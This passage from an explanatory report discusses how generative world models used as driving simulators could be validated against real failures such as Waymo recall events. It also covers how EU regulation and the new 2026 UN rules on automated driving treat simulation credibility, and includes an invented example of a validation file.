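The real car detected the water, so it seems more likely that it decided poorly what to do next than that it failed to recognise the water. A simulator could have reproduced that decision without modelling how the water affected the car. But if passing the test depended on whether the car kept control, the simulator also had to predict the effect of the water's depth, and a camera image may not show how deep the water is.

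Waymo could also use the recall events to test the world model, by starting a simulation shortly before each one, running the old software and counting how often the same failure occurs. If all 13 freeway failures recurred, Waymo could conclude with 95 percent confidence that the model reproduces more than about 79 percent of failures of this type. The real uncertainty would be greater, because 12 of the 13 happened on just two days and are probably not independent. Waymo would also need to simulate drives in which the old software handled a construction zone correctly, to measure how often the model generates a failure that did not happen.

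### What European rules require

EU Implementing Regulation 2022/1426 requires manufacturers to justify the simulations they use to get a driverless vehicle approved. The requirements cover the whole simulation toolchain, meaning all the programs and models that contribute to a virtual test.

The manufacturer has to compare the simulator with the real world on suitable measures, such as detection rates, positions over time or the moment when the car starts to brake. It also has to justify how much difference it accepts. The regulation sets no general limit. The manufacturer must then estimate how uncertainty in the data and the model affects the results, and add safety margins where necessary. All this goes into a "simulation handbook", which the approval authority assesses. The authority may also carry out physical tests.

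The part on simulation does not mention generative models, but its definition of a model is broad enough to include them. Some of its requirements suit them well. For a model that involves chance, the manufacturer has to measure how much the results vary and be able to repeat a run exactly. A tester can measure the variation by generating many rollouts from the same start. To repeat a run, the tester would store the initial noise along with the inputs and make sure that the computer repeats its calculations exactly.

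Other requirements are harder to apply to video models. The manufacturer has to search the range of input values for combinations that produce unstable or unrealistic behaviour. In a conventional simulator, those inputs might include speed, tyre grip and the distance to the next car. A video model also takes in camera images and sometimes free text, and nobody can search all possible images. Checking the code for logical errors would not reveal that a pedestrian vanishes from the generated video, because the code can work as intended while the trained network makes a bad prediction.

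Under the most demanding rule, the validation scenarios must be sufficient for the simulator to perform the same way in situations the manufacturer did not test. Learned models are weakest in those situations, as the ball experiments showed. A manufacturer could meet the rule more credibly by restricting the simulator to situations close to those it has validated.

The regulation also does not specifically require collision recall or a false collision rate. A manufacturer could report both as measures of accuracy, but it could instead report average position error, which is a poor guide to rare crashes.

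*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* amended these rules in March 2026 but left the part on simulation unchanged. Its main purpose was to let vehicles with automated valet parking exceed the existing limit of 1,500 registrations per vehicle type per year.

### The new United Nations rules

In June 2026, a United Nations forum in Geneva adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving. CTV News reports that countries voted on identical rules under two agreements. Countries in the 1958 agreement recognise one another's approvals. The 1998 agreement, which includes the United States, Canada and China, does not provide for this.

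Neither vote put the rules into force immediately. Under the 1958 agreement, a United Nations notice dated 30 July (2026) opened a six-month period for objections to the draft, provisionally numbered Regulation 185. The regulation takes effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the parties object. Under the 1998 agreement, each country still has to decide how to bring the rules into its own law. According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), a country may adopt all or part of them, or give notice that it cannot.

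UN News (2026) reports that test environments, including virtual ones, must meet strict credibility criteria. London writes in *Simulation Just Became a Legal Requirement* that the draft rules require manufacturers to document the simulator's assumptions, limits and numerical errors, and to explain any differences between simulated and real results. The draft sets no minimum accuracy, and the quality required depends on the risk. London works for rFpro, which sells driving simulators and stands to gain from such rules, but also points out that the industry still lacks common measures of simulation quality.

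The approach leaves a lot to the judgement of manufacturers and authorities. According to session notes in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*, the rules rely less on fixed tests with pass marks than on audits of the manufacturer's safety management, monitoring after release, and a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk.

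*Automated driving moves closer to deployment as UN adopts global safety framework* (2026), by CLEPA, the European association of car-part suppliers, calls the rules "strictly technology-neutral". If that description is accurate, the rules neither forbid generative world models nor subject them to special tests. This avoids tying the rules to one technique, but authorities will have to work out themselves that a model that generates its own traffic needs checks that a conventional simulator does not.

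Regulators are preparing more detailed guidance. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) lists March 2027 as the possible adoption date for an interpretation document. GlobalAutoRegs also reports that a separate United Nations group plans to submit a reference document on AI in vehicles in June 2027.

### What a validation file would contain

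A useful validation file for a generative world model would start with paired runs like those in the robot trials, but with vehicles on the road or a test track. The tester would generate several rollouts for each pair and repeat some of the physical runs to measure chance variation.

The file would then report disagreements by type of situation. Here is an invented extract, in which a failure means a collision or entry into a closed or flooded road:

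| Situation | Paired runs | Real failures reproduced | False failures in safe runs | Permitted use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car cuts in on a highway | 400 | 68 of 80 | 6 of 320 | Estimating failure rates in similar cut-ins |
| Closed ramp or lane | 60 | 9 of 13 | 1 of 47 | Finding failures |
| Standing water on a faster road | 3 | 0 of 1 | 0 of 2 | None |

In the first row, recall is 85 percent, with a 95 percent interval from about 76 to 91 percent. Correcting a measured failure rate for the model's errors would increase the standard error by only about a fifth. In the second row, recall could be from about 42 to 87 percent, so the tester could learn from the failures that appear but should not treat a test without failures as evidence of safety.

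The real failures needed for such a file are scarce. A company can stage cut-ins on a test track with soft dummy vehicles and add failures from its own fleet, including those that led to a recall. Near misses are just as necessary and easier to collect. If a test of about 300 near misses produced no false collisions, it would show with 95 percent confidence that the false collision rate in similar near misses is below 1 percent.

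The limits of use should cover speed, weather, road type and run length, and should name the exact versions of the world model and the driving software. Changing either one would require new pairs, because a new world model may fail in different places and new driving software may enter situations that the old pairs did not cover.

An outsider would also need the underlying runs, or at least an authority with continued access to them. A proposal for the United Nations rules, which GlobalAutoRegs lists as from December 2025, discusses how long manufacturers should keep simulation-validation data. After an accident, investigators could use those data to check whether the company had simulated a similar situation and whether the file allowed it to rely on the result.
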